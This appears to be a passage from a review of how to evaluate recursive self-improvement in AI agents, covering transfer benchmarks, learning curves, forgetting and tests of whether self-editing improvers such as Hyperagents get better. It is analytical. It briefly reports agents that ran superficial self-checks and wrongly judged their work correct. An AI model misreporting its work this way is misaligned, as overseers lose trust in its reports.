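Piao and colleagues' remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), stores a guide to writing skills instead of the skills themselves. When a task arrives, the model reads the guide along with the task's files and tools, writes a skill for that task, uses it, and throws it away. Column names go into the temporary skill, so they can't mislead the agent on the next task.

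The guide has six parts, including ones on how to choose tools and how to check a result. After a failed training task, the model finds the first step that went wrong and rewrites the part of the guide that should have prevented it. GSO keeps the new version only if $R - 2B > 0$, where $R$ is the number of selection tasks it fixes and $B$ is the number it breaks. An edit that breaks one task must therefore fix at least three to be accepted.

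GSO had the highest held-out score on all six benchmarks, beating the next-best method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. However, unlike the other methods, it made an extra call to the model for each test task, checked its own output and could retry once. Some of the results are also hard to explain by learning from practice. For example, on scientific graphics, GSO scored 5 points lower in training than the agent with no skill, but 11.7 points higher in the test. Piao and colleagues say their experiment shows that the method works as a whole, but not which part is responsible. Giving the other methods the same retry would help settle that, as would testing GSO with its original, human-written guide.

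Another remedy is to train on more varied tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different domains, so that a change to the harness has to work for all of them at once. Variety can also help a lot within one kind of task. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on a single repeated game of Combat, a card game, and another on newly generated games of the same difficulty. The agent trained on the repeated game scored 0.772 on unseen games of that difficulty and 0.507 on harder ones, while the agent trained on new games scored 1.433 and 1.314.

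### From the same task to a different capability

Piao and colleagues tested only transfer to new tasks of the same kind. SelfImprove-Bench tests transfer to progressively less similar tasks, using games because a program can generate new ones at any chosen difficulty. Farm (growing crops for profit) and Combat mainly require planning. Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules, require reasoning. The other two games, which involve collecting resources in Minecraft and steering a ball through a maze called Astray, mainly require exploration.

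Xu and colleagues compared three methods, each with a frozen language model. ACE adds to a playbook of tips, AHE rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and control code, and HyperAgents uses an improver that can edit the agent's whole code repository. They tested each method on six games at most of the benchmark's levels, for 18 cases per level. The published results for the last level cover only HyperAgents, on eight pairs of a practice game and a test game.

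| Level | What the agent faces | Cases in which its score rose |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A game it has already played | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New games of the same type and difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder games of the same type | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | A different type of game that needs the same capability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A type of game that needs a different capability | 5 of 8 |

From G1 to G3, gains become less common as the test moves further from practice. The figure for G0 is probably low because the replays take place during practice, before the agent has finished learning.

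The form of a lesson can affect how well it transfers to new tasks. On Combat, ACE wrote advice to compare plans by how much health they leave the player. AHE and HyperAgents wrote programs that search through plans and pick the one that leaves the most health. On harder Combat games, ACE's score rose from 0.227 to 0.385, while AHE's rose from 0.301 to 1.196 and HyperAgents' from 0.233 to 1.314. A search program also works on longer games, whereas a model following written advice still has to do the calculation itself.

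Transfer between different games often worked in only one direction. All three methods did better at Sweepmine after practising Hero, and slightly worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine. The wording of the lessons doesn't explain this. ACE's lessons from Hero were mostly general, according to a language model that classified them, while about nine in ten of AHE's were specific to Hero. Yet AHE gained more than ACE on Sweepmine. Piao and colleagues also found that the effects of single edits were hard to predict from their text.

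Xu and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods can reverse on harder games. On Farm, HyperAgents scored higher than AHE at the difficulty used for practice (1.179 to 1.080) but lower on harder games (0.942 to 1.069). AHE led on the harder games because its initial harness already scored 1.073 on them, and practice lowered that score slightly. HyperAgents was the better learner, since practice raised its score on those games by 0.085, from 0.857.

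In two games, the method that gained most at the ordinary difficulty got worse on harder tasks. In the maze, HyperAgents rose from 0.400 to 0.520 at the ordinary difficulty but slipped from 0.244 to 0.222 on harder mazes, where AHE rose from 0.222 to 0.378. In Minecraft, the method was AHE, which fell from 1.000 to 0.600 on the harder tasks. Each game had only five fixed evaluation tasks, so these reversals are suggestive at best, but they are still a good reason not to choose a learning method from its results at a single difficulty.

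### When the score for improvement misleads

Raw gains are hard to compare across games, because half a point may be easy to gain in one and impossible in another. Xu and colleagues therefore use the Headroom-Closed Index (HCI), the share of the available improvement that the agent achieved. If $s_b$ is the average score before learning, $s_a$ the average score after it, and $s_r$ a reference score that stands for very good play, then

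$$\text{HCI} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{s_r - s_b}.$$

On new Sweepmine games of the practised difficulty, ACE rose from 0.134 to 0.316. The reference is 1, which an agent gets for marking every mine without a wasted move. The index is

$$\frac{0.316 - 0.134}{1 - 0.134} = \frac{0.182}{0.866} \approx 21\%.$$

The index becomes erratic when the agent starts close to the reference, because the denominator is then very small. ACE improved less on Farm, from 0.997 to 1.145, than on Sweepmine, but its index on Farm was 81%. AHE's score on Farm fell by only 0.025, from 1.105 to 1.080, which gives an index of −33.8%. When AHE replayed Minecraft tasks, a drop from 0.903 to 0.728 gave an index of −179.4%. AHE's largest drop, from 1.000 to 0.600 on the harder Minecraft tasks, has no index because AHE started exactly at the reference, which makes the denominator zero.

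The index also depends on the choice of reference score, $s_r$. Solving the formula for $s_r$ with AHE's figures on Farm gives 1.179, which is exactly HyperAgents' final score. HyperAgents' index of 100% therefore compares it with itself and doesn't show that it played Farm as well as possible. The version of HyperAgents that had practised Combat scored 1.191 on Farm, an index of 109%.

An evaluator can avoid these problems by reporting the pre-learning and post-learning scores alongside the index, choosing the reference before the experiment, and omitting the index when the starting gap is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

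### Where lessons do carry over

Recuris, the system in which a fixed Meta-Agent repairs the memory of a working agent, provides some of the best evidence for transfer. Yu and colleagues tested it on 114 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, such as returning one item and exchanging another. They split the tasks before any learning began. The Meta-Agent read failures from 16 tasks, another 12 were used to decide whether to accept its changes, and the remaining 86 were used only in the final test.

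Without learned lessons, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of its attempts at the 86 tasks. Yu and colleagues tested nine versions of the memory from three learning runs, and eight of them raised this rate by 9 to 17 points. Because of a fault, the agent never loaded the ninth version during the test, and its gain of 3.8 points was within the range of chance. This accidental control suggests that the lessons caused the other gains. Across the nine versions, the success rate also correlated almost perfectly with how often the agent made the database changes a customer needed. The agent had learned to carry out the returns it promised, which is useful for any order.

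The 17-point gain may overstate transfer because it comes from the best of the nine versions, chosen by its scores on the held-out tasks themselves. The final version from the same run gained 9.3 points. Yu and colleagues' larger headline gain, 23.3 points, covers all 114 tasks, including the 28 used to write and select the memory, so it is weaker evidence of transfer.

The lessons helped only where similar failures remained. On two sets of unseen airline tasks, the agent already succeeded 73% and 81% of the time, and the memory made no clear difference to either. Most of the failures that a lesson could fix were in the training and selection sets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of largely unrelated command-line tasks, none of the 13 learning runs produced a change that passed selection. So if scores on held-out tasks don't improve, the agent may have learned nothing, or it may have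 had no chance to use what it learned.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed *EvoAgentBench* to rule out the second explanation. They analysed agents' attempts at tasks in web research, programming contests, software repair and office work, and identified procedures that different tasks shared. They then chose 528 training tasks and 267 held-out tasks so that every held-out task shared at least one procedure with a training task.

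Gao and colleagues tested three automatic learning methods with three models and two harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations of model, harness and field per method. GEPA made the agent worse in four combinations, ReasoningBank in six, and Memento, which retrieves the most similar past case, in seven. The worst result was on software repair, where Memento lowered one agent's success rate from 45.8% to 9.5%. With the same model in the other harness, Memento raised the success rate by 2.9 points.

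For comparison, Gao and colleagues used their own pipeline to write skills from the training tasks, then supplied each held-out task with the skills for its group of procedures. These skills helped in all 24 combinations, by an average of 5.8 to 10.5 points depending on the model. So the training tasks did contain useful lessons, and the automatic methods often failed to find them or to retrieve the right ones. The comparison favours these skills, because Gao and colleagues identified each held-out task's group by looking at its correct answer and at attempts to solve it. A real agent wouldn't have that information, so the gains show how much was available to learn, which may be more than an agent could be expected to learn.

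Lessons can also transfer between fields that share tools but little else. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent lessons only from coding benchmarks other than the one they were testing. Averaged over six benchmarks, the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved at least once in three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points.

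General advice transferred best. Raw records of past commands raised GPT-5-mini's average by only about a point and lowered its score on two of the six benchmarks. One agent copied an old command with an option its software no longer accepted, and the program crashed. Another agent, while repairing a large web framework, followed a lesson from programming contests to test each small fix with a short script, and solved a task it had previously failed.

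Kim, Kang and colleagues asked a language model to classify the reasons for such successes, and strategies for designing algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, following the required output format and verifying the result. The same habits could also do harm, as some agents ran superficial checks of their own, became confident that the work was correct, and missed what the task required.

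### Which breadth of transfer bears on RSI

To claim self-improvement, an agent must at least do better on new tasks of the same kind, because otherwise it may only have memorized its practice tasks. Wider transfer makes an agent more useful but doesn't by itself make it more recursive. For example, the booking assistant's notes might also help with hotels and flights without helping it write better notes. HyperAgents did better on some games that required a different capability, but in Xu and colleagues' main experiment it kept no changes to its improver.

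Transfer from practised tasks matters for recursion only if it makes an agent better at improving agents. That work includes finding out why an attempt failed, deciding what to change, and checking whether the change helped. An agent that practised on some AI research problems and became better at the rest could matter for takeoff even if its lessons transferred to nothing else.

AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, comes closest to this among the systems with published transfer results. Srikanth and colleagues tested the rewritten agents on benchmarks outside the improvement run. Some of the largest gains came on WeatherBench 2, where the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the tasks used for selection. This is good evidence that the agents got better at improving technical code in general. The team's ignition test did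 not settle whether the agents also got better at rewriting research agents.

The working habits in Kim, Kang and colleagues' study, such as inspecting before editing and verifying afterwards, would also help an improver, but the study measured only whether the agent solved more coding tasks.

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) tested directly whether the ability to learn carries over to new tasks. One copy of a small model attempted tasks, and another, the "reflector", read the attempts and wrote better instructions. They trained only the reflector, then tested it on types of task it had not seen. In the household game ALFWorld, it had practised on tasks such as heating and cleaning objects. On the new task of cooling an object and putting it away, the model attempting the task succeeded 49.2% of the time with the trained reflector's instructions,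 compared with 42.4% with an untrained reflector's.

Results on a different benchmark were mixed. Shalev and colleagues trained two reflectors on MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games, and tested them on ALFWorld. The reflector that read five attempts at a time beat the untrained model on four of six task types, but the one that read three at a time did worse on all six. The scores are somewhat inflated because they chose the best of ten sets of instructions using the same tasks on which they reported its score. Both the trained reflectors and the untrained model had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores.

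A fixed training program written by people improved the successful reflector, so even that reflector didn't improve itself. But the test has the right design for studying recursive self-improvement. It holds out whole families of tasks and measures how much an agent improves when the reflector has to learn about each family from scratch.

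## Following the gain over many rounds

A held-out test before and after learning can show that an agent improved, but not whether it is still improving. Suppose the booking assistant succeeds on 40% of held-out requests when it has no notes and on 70% after five monthly rounds of learning. A few early notes about common booking forms may have produced nearly all of the gain, in which case the sixth month will add almost nothing. The same two scores would also result if the assistant had improved by the same amount every month, or by more each month than the month before.

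### Collecting the curve

To tell these cases apart, the evaluator saves a copy of the agent after every round and tests each copy on the same held-out tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) follows this procedure. The curve starts with the agent's initial state, and each copy is frozen during testing, as in a transfer test.

An alternative is to test agents on new tasks at each checkpoint. In the dungeon game NetHack, *Agent Plasticity* (2026) has its agents play ten new games at each checkpoint and then learn from them. The agents can't have seen these games before, but one batch may happen to be easier than the next, which distorts the curve. Developers also tend to change the test as an agent improves, so that it stays informative. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) does this, but also scores every version of the agent on the original test,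 so the whole curve is measured against the same standard.

Each point on the curve needs a record of the tokens, computing time and human help used in that round. If an engineer repaired the assistant's calendar tool in the fourth month, some of that month's gain is due to the repair. Zheng, Xue and colleagues built SEAGym, an environment that records resource use and replays old tasks, because a single curve may not show that an update used more resources or damaged earlier behaviour.

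The curve should show the version that each round produced, even if the developers threw it away, because a curve of the best version so far can never fall. *VISTA* (2026), which revises the harness of a simulated robot, warns that its own rising curves follow from the selection rule and don't mean that every revision helped.

### Three shapes

Here are three invented histories for the booking assistant, in per cent of held-out requests completed.

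| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 40 | 55 | 63 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| Steady | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| Accelerating | 40 | 41 | 43 | 47 | 55 | 70 |

Gains often level off. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model on its own best rewrites of computer-checked proofs, and most of the gain comes in the first two or three rounds. Later rounds add nothing or make the model worse, probably because it has already learned the most common ways to tidy a proof. *Compiled Agency* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents that write game-playing programs. With each of the leading models, the programs reached 90% of their final level within the first 25% to 40% of a session.

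Whether an agent keeps improving over many rounds can depend on the source of its feedback. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), further rounds of revising skills kept helping when the feedback came from outside, but not when the agent reviewed its own work.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* smooths the gain per round and declares a plateau only when several values in a row fall below a threshold. Even then, the agent may still be trying changes that haven't yet worked.

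The gains in a steady curve can be very valuable to users, but an unchanged improver with a good supply of new lessons could produce them. Of the three curves, only the accelerating one fits compounding, and confirming that compounding caused it still requires the comparison with a frozen improver.

### How a ceiling changes the shape

No success rate can go above 100%, so every curve that gets near the top has to flatten. One remedy is to plot the log-odds of success,

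$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the success rate. This has no upper limit. Suppose the assistant's odds of success double in every round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 88.9 | 94.1 | 97.0 |
| Gain (points) | | 16.7 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Share of remaining failures removed (%) | | 33 | 40 | 44 | 47 | 48 |

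These results level off in percentage points but rise steadily in log-odds. The share of remaining failures that each round removes also grows. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, and distrust any acceleration that appears on only one scale.

Log-odds also become unreliable near a perfect score. On 100 held-out requests, going from 97 successes to 99 roughly triples the odds, raising the log-odds by 1.1, but the two extra successes could easily be luck. If two of the requests are impossible, the curve will flatten whatever scale is used.

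Harder tasks are a better remedy, because they show directly whether the agent can still improve. In the strategy game StarCraft II, *Compiled Agency* found that progress levelled off against computer opponents the programs could beat comfortably, but not against opponents at the limit of the programs' ability. An evaluator who tested only the easier opponents would have concluded that progress had stopped.

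The length of task that an agent can complete has no built-in ceiling either. The evaluator times skilled people on a wide range of tasks and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If this length goes from 10 minutes to 20 and then 40, it can still keep rising. But long tasks are expensive to build and run, and going from 10 minutes to 20 may be much easier or harder than going from 10 hours to 20 hours.

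### How easier tasks imitate acceleration

Suppose the booking assistant has stopped learning and completes 90% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones every month. As the office staff learn what it is good at, they raise the monthly share of easy requests they give it from 10% to 15%, 25%, 45% and finally 85%. Its overall success rate rises from 36% to 39%, 45%, 57% and 81%. The gain doubles every month, although the assistant is no more capable than before.

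The same thing can happen when an agent chooses its own practice tasks. Testing on the same held-out tasks each time removes the problem. When that isn't possible, the evaluator can subtract the score that a copy of the agent without memory gets on each task, as *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does. In the booking example, the copy's scores would rise just as fast, so the difference would stay at zero. Subtraction doesn't remove every effect of difficulty, though, because memory has less room to raise the score on an easy task.

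### What the benchmarks find

Asawa and colleagues built six series of tasks, each with a hidden regularity to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have cryptic names, and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, some of the names and formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the prompt, achieved 25.4% of the improvement available over the same system without memory. Elaborate memory did worse. With GPT-5.4, the ACE playbook achieved 8.6% at $62.80 per run, while keeping the history achieved 20.1% at $18.40.

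The best system's curves differ widely across the six series. In sales forecasting, its reward rose by the third task and then held steady. In the radio-channel mapping series, it built up knowledge more gradually. In three of the six, it barely outperformed the copy without memory. On the database questions, much of the gap arose because the copy without memory often scored zero. Asawa and colleagues don't describe acceleration in any of the six series.

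In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, ordered from easy to hard. Because later tasks were harder, an agent's raw score could fall while it was learning, so they compared agents that kept their experience with agents that started each task afresh. Keeping experience raised the average reward in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, and the average gain across all 15 was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an average over 100 tasks doesn't show whether experience helped more on the ninetieth task than on the tenth.

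Their second comparison is more informative about what the agents had learned. Across three fields and two models, the average score was 0.469 for agents that started afresh, 0.585 for agents that kept their history and feedback, and 0.582 for agents that also maintained a library of skills. The library helped when answers had to be exact and tended to hurt on open-ended tasks. GPT-4o built a larger library than the newer GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often.

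*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants on 26 scenarios of about eight sessions each, 204 in all. The conversation was cleared between sessions, so lessons could carry over only through saved memory, and the test sessions were run with and without access to that memory. Memory raised the average score by 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the model. It helped most with remembering facts and replacing outdated ones, and least with finding information already in storage and reusing multi-step procedures. The effect also depended on the type of assistant. Among assistants running on the same model, memory lowered the score of one, Agent-Zero, by 0.08.

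This is good evidence that stored experience helps later sessions, but the difference between memory on and memory off is a single number for each scenario. Xue and colleagues call the ability they measure a foundation for recursive self-improvement but not its full form, and they leave longer sequences to future work.

### Forgetting and decline

An agent can also lose abilities as it learns. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* tests for this with EvoPathBench, a simulated market based partly on real trading data. It compares agents that carry experience forward in nine different ways with one that carries nothing forward. It tests a frozen copy of each agent before the first of five learning rounds and after every round.

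Some agents practised the same kind of market five times. Those using the method SkillBoost then gained 1.60 on the benchmark's scale in similar markets, but only 0.54 when the market data or the other traders also changed. Those using SkillOpt gained 0.76 in similar markets and did worse than the non-learning agent in changed ones. Averaged over the benchmark, SkillBoost's gain was 46% larger than SkillOpt's, but it used 2.4 times as many extra tokens.

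Other agents practised one kind of market for two rounds and then three different kinds. When the researchers retested SkillOpt on the first kind, its score had fallen in 20.8% of cases. The non-learning agent's score fell in 23.6% of cases purely by chance, so the frequency of SkillOpt's losses is not evidence of forgetting. But when scores did fall, SkillOpt lost 5.6 on average, compared with 3.1 for the non-learning agent. Counting only how often scores fall would miss this difference, so evaluators need to report the worst runs as well as the average.

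A third group learned one rule over three rounds, and then the rule changed for the next two. No method adapted reliably better than the agent that learned nothing. An assistant would face the same problem if it learned that a restaurant rejects parties larger than four and the restaurant then expanded.

Updates can do harm from the start when the set of examples is small or unbalanced. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a system that looks for symptoms in doctors' notes. One agent classifies the notes, others explain its mistakes, and others rewrite its prompt to fix them. Over seven rounds, the system learned from 200 notes and was tested on another 200.

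The system's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, fell for all three symptoms between the first round and the last. It dropped from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain, and from 0.25 to 0.09 for the "brain fog" of Long COVID. On brain fog, the system swung between finding every case and finding none, as each correction went too far. It was still at least 95% accurate in the rounds where it found none, because only 3% of the notes mentioned brain fog. As Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out, a system that always answers "no" would be 97% accurate.

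Cagan and colleagues first tried a supervising agent that redirected the process whenever progress stalled. For brain fog, this approach reached its best score on the practice notes, 0.47, but scored zero on the new ones. They then let all seven rounds finish and picked the version that did best on the practice notes. This avoided the collapse, but the version picked for every symptom came from the first round, so the six later rounds contributed nothing to the final results.

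The brain fog figures are based on about six positive notes in the test set, so a single note can change them a lot. Shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost a larger share of its score than chest pain did, which doesn't fit Cagan and colleagues' statement that performance fell more on rarer symptoms. The study shows clearly that repeated self-correction can make an agent worse, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

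Scores also fell after a peak in *RSIBench-Data* (2026), where agents repeatedly redesign the data used to train a model. In 23 cases, an agent continued after reaching its best score. It finished below that score in 18 of them and only returned to it in the other five. Some of this is probably because the best score was partly luck.

### Accepting only changes that help

RSEA, an agent that rewrites its own strategy, skills and playbook, accepts a new version only if its score doesn't fall on tasks set aside for this check. On the household game ALFWorld, it succeeded 69.3% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the same model without learning. It was not significantly worse than that model on any of four benchmarks. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which updated its notes without such a check, did slightly better on ALFWorld, at 70.7%, but scored 0.14 on a simulated online shop, compared with 0.43 for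 the model without learning.

The check is worth having, but it makes the curve harder to interpret. RSEA's score on the tasks used for the check can't fall, even if the agent has stopped learning, so the curve has to be measured on held-out tasks.

A check can also reject good changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, a stricter acceptance rule cut the share of harmful decisions from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed a better version 16.5% of the time. The rule reduced harmful decisions mainly by accepting fewer versions, and was no better at predicting which ones would do well on new tasks. A curve may therefore level off because the check is rejecting useful changes, even though the improver is still producing them.

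### What a few rounds can show

*Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that looks most like acceleration, from two cycles of MASS. A single model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks, judges the results and proposes changes. In each cycle, the model first searches for better workflows, which are written plans for dividing a task among copies of itself. It then trains on its best attempts, and the trained model starts the next cycle.

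Stronger outside models judged the results on three held-out research tasks. They preferred the first-cycle model to the original in 53.9% of judgments, the second-cycle model to the first-cycle one in 60.8%, and the second-cycle model to the original in 69.9%. The second cycle seems to have added more than the first. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at judging and at designing workflows. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%.

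The original model also carried out workflows from both versions. The first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons, which is more direct evidence of a better improver. However, the 12 tasks include the eight the model had trained on.

The public benchmarks show no consistent acceleration. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the score rose from 28.8% to 30.4% and then to 31.7%, so the second gain was slightly smaller. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.3% and then to 35.2%.

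Two cycles give only two gains, and if both are really equal, chance will make the second look larger about half the time. Let $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the three scores. The change in the gain is

$$(s_2 - s_1) - (s_1 - s_0) = s_2 - 2s_1 + s_0.$$

If each score varies independently by chance with standard deviation $\sigma$, this change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma$, or about $2.4\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, as in the earlier calculations, that is 3.7 points. In a single run, a second gain would have to be about seven points larger than the first to be distinguishable from chance variation.

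More rounds make the estimate much more precise. If the gain changes by the same amount every round, fitting a quadratic curve to the six scores from five rounds reduces the uncertainty in that amount to about $0.33\sigma$, or half a point. But successive versions in one run share their early notes, so the evaluator needs several complete runs as well as many rounds.

By this standard, the five rounds of EvoPathBench and the seven of the clinical study can reveal a large early gain, a collapse or a clear slowdown, but not whether a plateau is permanent or an acceleration will last. In the invented accelerating curve, for example, the gain roughly doubles each round, and one more doubling would take the assistant from 70% to the ceiling.

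Some experiments run longer. *Agent Plasticity* follows chess agents for 20 rounds and NetHack agents for 40, and Weco's main AIDE² run had 100 steps. Even a curve this long shows only how well the agent does its tasks, so a claim about the improver needs a separate test.

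## Testing whether the agent has become better at improving itself

The score rose during AIDE²'s 100-step run, even though the agent that did the rewriting had the same code at the last step as at the first, so a rising score does not by itself show that the improver has got better. To test that, an evaluator has to give the old and new versions of the improver the same thing to improve and compare the results.

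### The swap test

To test whether the booking assistant that rewrote its own instruction for writing lessons has become better at improving itself, the evaluator saves both versions of the instruction and sets aside all the notes the assistant has collected. Two fresh copies of the assistant attempt the same 50 new requests. After each failure, one copy writes a lesson using the old instruction and the other uses the new one. Neither copy may change its instruction during the test. The evaluator then freezes both sets of notes and tests them on 100 held-out requests. Suppose the assistant completes 40 of these with no notes, 52 with the notes from the old instruction and 61 with the notes from the new one. The old instruction produced a gain of 12 percentage points and the new one a gain of 21. If the difference persists over enough runs, the assistant has become better at improving itself.

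The instructions are frozen because the agent might otherwise rewrite the old one during the test and make it as good as the new one. The requests are new because an improver can pick up facts about its old tasks. If the rewritten instruction includes "remember that most forms reject parties larger than four", the improver will write better notes about restaurants without being any better at working out why something failed. A stronger test therefore uses a different kind of task, such as hotel bookings or expense claims.

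Both improvers also need the same token budget, not just the same number of edits, because an improver that reads every past trajectory before each edit may use ten times as many tokens as one that reads only the last failure.

In many systems one program both does the tasks and improves itself. The evaluator can still separate the two jobs by using the evolved version only as the improver and giving it a copy of the original agent to improve.

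### When a task score can stand in for the test

Each comparison in a swap test requires several complete runs of self-improvement. For coding agents, a benchmark score can arguably take the place of these tests. Changing a program on request and changing one's own program are both coding tasks, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark has probably become better at editing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which edits a copy of its own code. The system tests the edited copy on a coding benchmark, adds successful variants to an archive, and picks agents from the archive to edit themselves next. Older variants stay available because a mediocre agent can lead to better ones. According to *Hyperagents*, the system raised its score on Polyglot, a benchmark of changes to code repositories, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

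The argument covers only part of self-improvement, which also requires deciding what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure written by people analyzes the agent's past results and code, then writes an instruction for the next edit. The agent can't modify that procedure. The agent's benchmark score is therefore evidence of how well it carries out edits, but much weaker evidence of how well it would choose them.

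The argument fails outside coding. *Hyperagents* tested it by adapting the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure to two other domains: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The best agents raised the held-out score from 0.0 to 0.590 in the first domain and from 0.060 to 0.348 in the second. *Hyperagents* then used agents from these runs as improvers in a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 attempts at producing a better grader, the median gain was zero. The fixed procedure still governed what these agents changed, so it may partly explain the result. But the agents' much higher task scores did not predict how well they would improve another agent.

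Unlike its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify next by the combined success of each agent's descendants, according to Srikanth and colleagues. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the benchmark and its modified copies average 48%, while agent B solves 42% and its copies average 52%. A search guided by each agent's own score would keep modifying A, but one guided by descendants' scores would switch to B because its copies perform better.

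The scores of an agent's descendants are a better measure of recursive improvement than its own score, but they can depend both on how well the agent edits code and on how easy its own code is to build on. An evaluator could separate these two factors by having A and B each edit the same third agent.

### Hyperagents

Hyperagents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system edit the part of itself that decides what to change. Each hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including itself. Both start out very simple. The task agent makes one call to a frozen language model. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the past results and the number of iterations left, and may change any part of the code. The rules for scoring hyperagents and choosing which one to modify next stay fixed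 in the main experiments.

The meta agents added tools for their own work, including a memory of diagnoses and a performance tracker that compares the average score of recent versions with that of earlier ones. In one run on paper review, the meta agent noted in its memory that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine them. A later revision overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. The meta agent noted this too, and its next edit added explicit criteria for rejection.

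After 100 iterations, Hyperagents had a median score of 0.710 on held-out paper reviews, against 0.0 when the researchers kept the original meta agent unchanged. The version with an editable meta agent also scored higher on robot rewards. On Polyglot, Hyperagents finished at 26.7%, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine, though it started from a lower score. This fits the argument that an editable meta agent helps less in coding, where practice at the task already improves self-editing.

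Comparing an editable improver with a fixed one shows whether being able to edit the improver helped over a whole run. It doesn't show whether the improver at the end of the run is a better improver in general. For that, the researchers defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed meta agent $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and may generate up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants. Let $A^*_k$ be the one with the best score on a validation set. Then

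$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = P_{\text{test}}(A^*_k) - P_{\text{test}}(A),$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ is performance on separate test tasks. This is a swap test with the budget measured in modifications.

The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and tested them on mathematics grading with $k = 50$. They chose one hyperagent from each of five runs by how much its descendants had improved on it, giving less credit to improvements that came many generations later. They also separated the two halves of each hyperagent so that they could replace either the task agent or the meta agent with its original version. The median imp@50 scores were as follows.

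| | Original task agent | Evolved task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.0 | 0.100 |
| Evolved meta agent | 0.620 | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. This is the clearest published evidence that a language-model agent has become better at improving agents, and the result holds in a domain the meta agent had never worked on.

With five runs on each side, the exact two-sided version of the paper's significance test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the reported p < 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or an approximation. This hardly matters for the main comparison, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They run from 0 to 0.130 with both halves original and from 0.540 to 0.630 with both evolved. The figure of 0.100 is much less certain, with an interval from 0 to 0.560.

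A bigger problem is that the test's starting point, the original task agent, scored 0.0 on mathematics grading because its answers were not in the required format, as the researchers acknowledge. It had scored 0.0 on paper review for the same reason, and paper review was one of the domains where the meta agents had evolved. So a meta agent that had learned little more than to check the output format first could have produced much of the gap. That would be a real but narrow improvement in its ability to improve agents. Repeating the test with a starting agent that already formats its answers correctly would show how much else the meta agents had learned.

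One experiment did start from a competent agent. The researchers gave an evolved meta agent ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for this benchmark, and ran the system for 200 iterations. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The format was not an obstacle here, so the evolved meta agent could evidently do more than fix format problems. But we can't credit the four-point gain to its evolution without also knowing how much the original meta agent could improve ProofAutoGrader.

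The advantage also shrinks over time. In another comparison, both the evolved and the original hyperagents ran for 200 iterations on mathematics grading and could keep editing their meta agents. The evolved ones finished at 0.640 and the original ones at 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper notes that progress gets harder at higher scores, which would narrow the gap. Still, the simplest reading is that the evolved hyperagents had a head start and the original ones caught up. An evaluator should therefore report imp@k for several values of $k$, because an improver can be much faster without reaching a higher final score.

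The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and note that the tasks, the language models and the scoring were all fixed.

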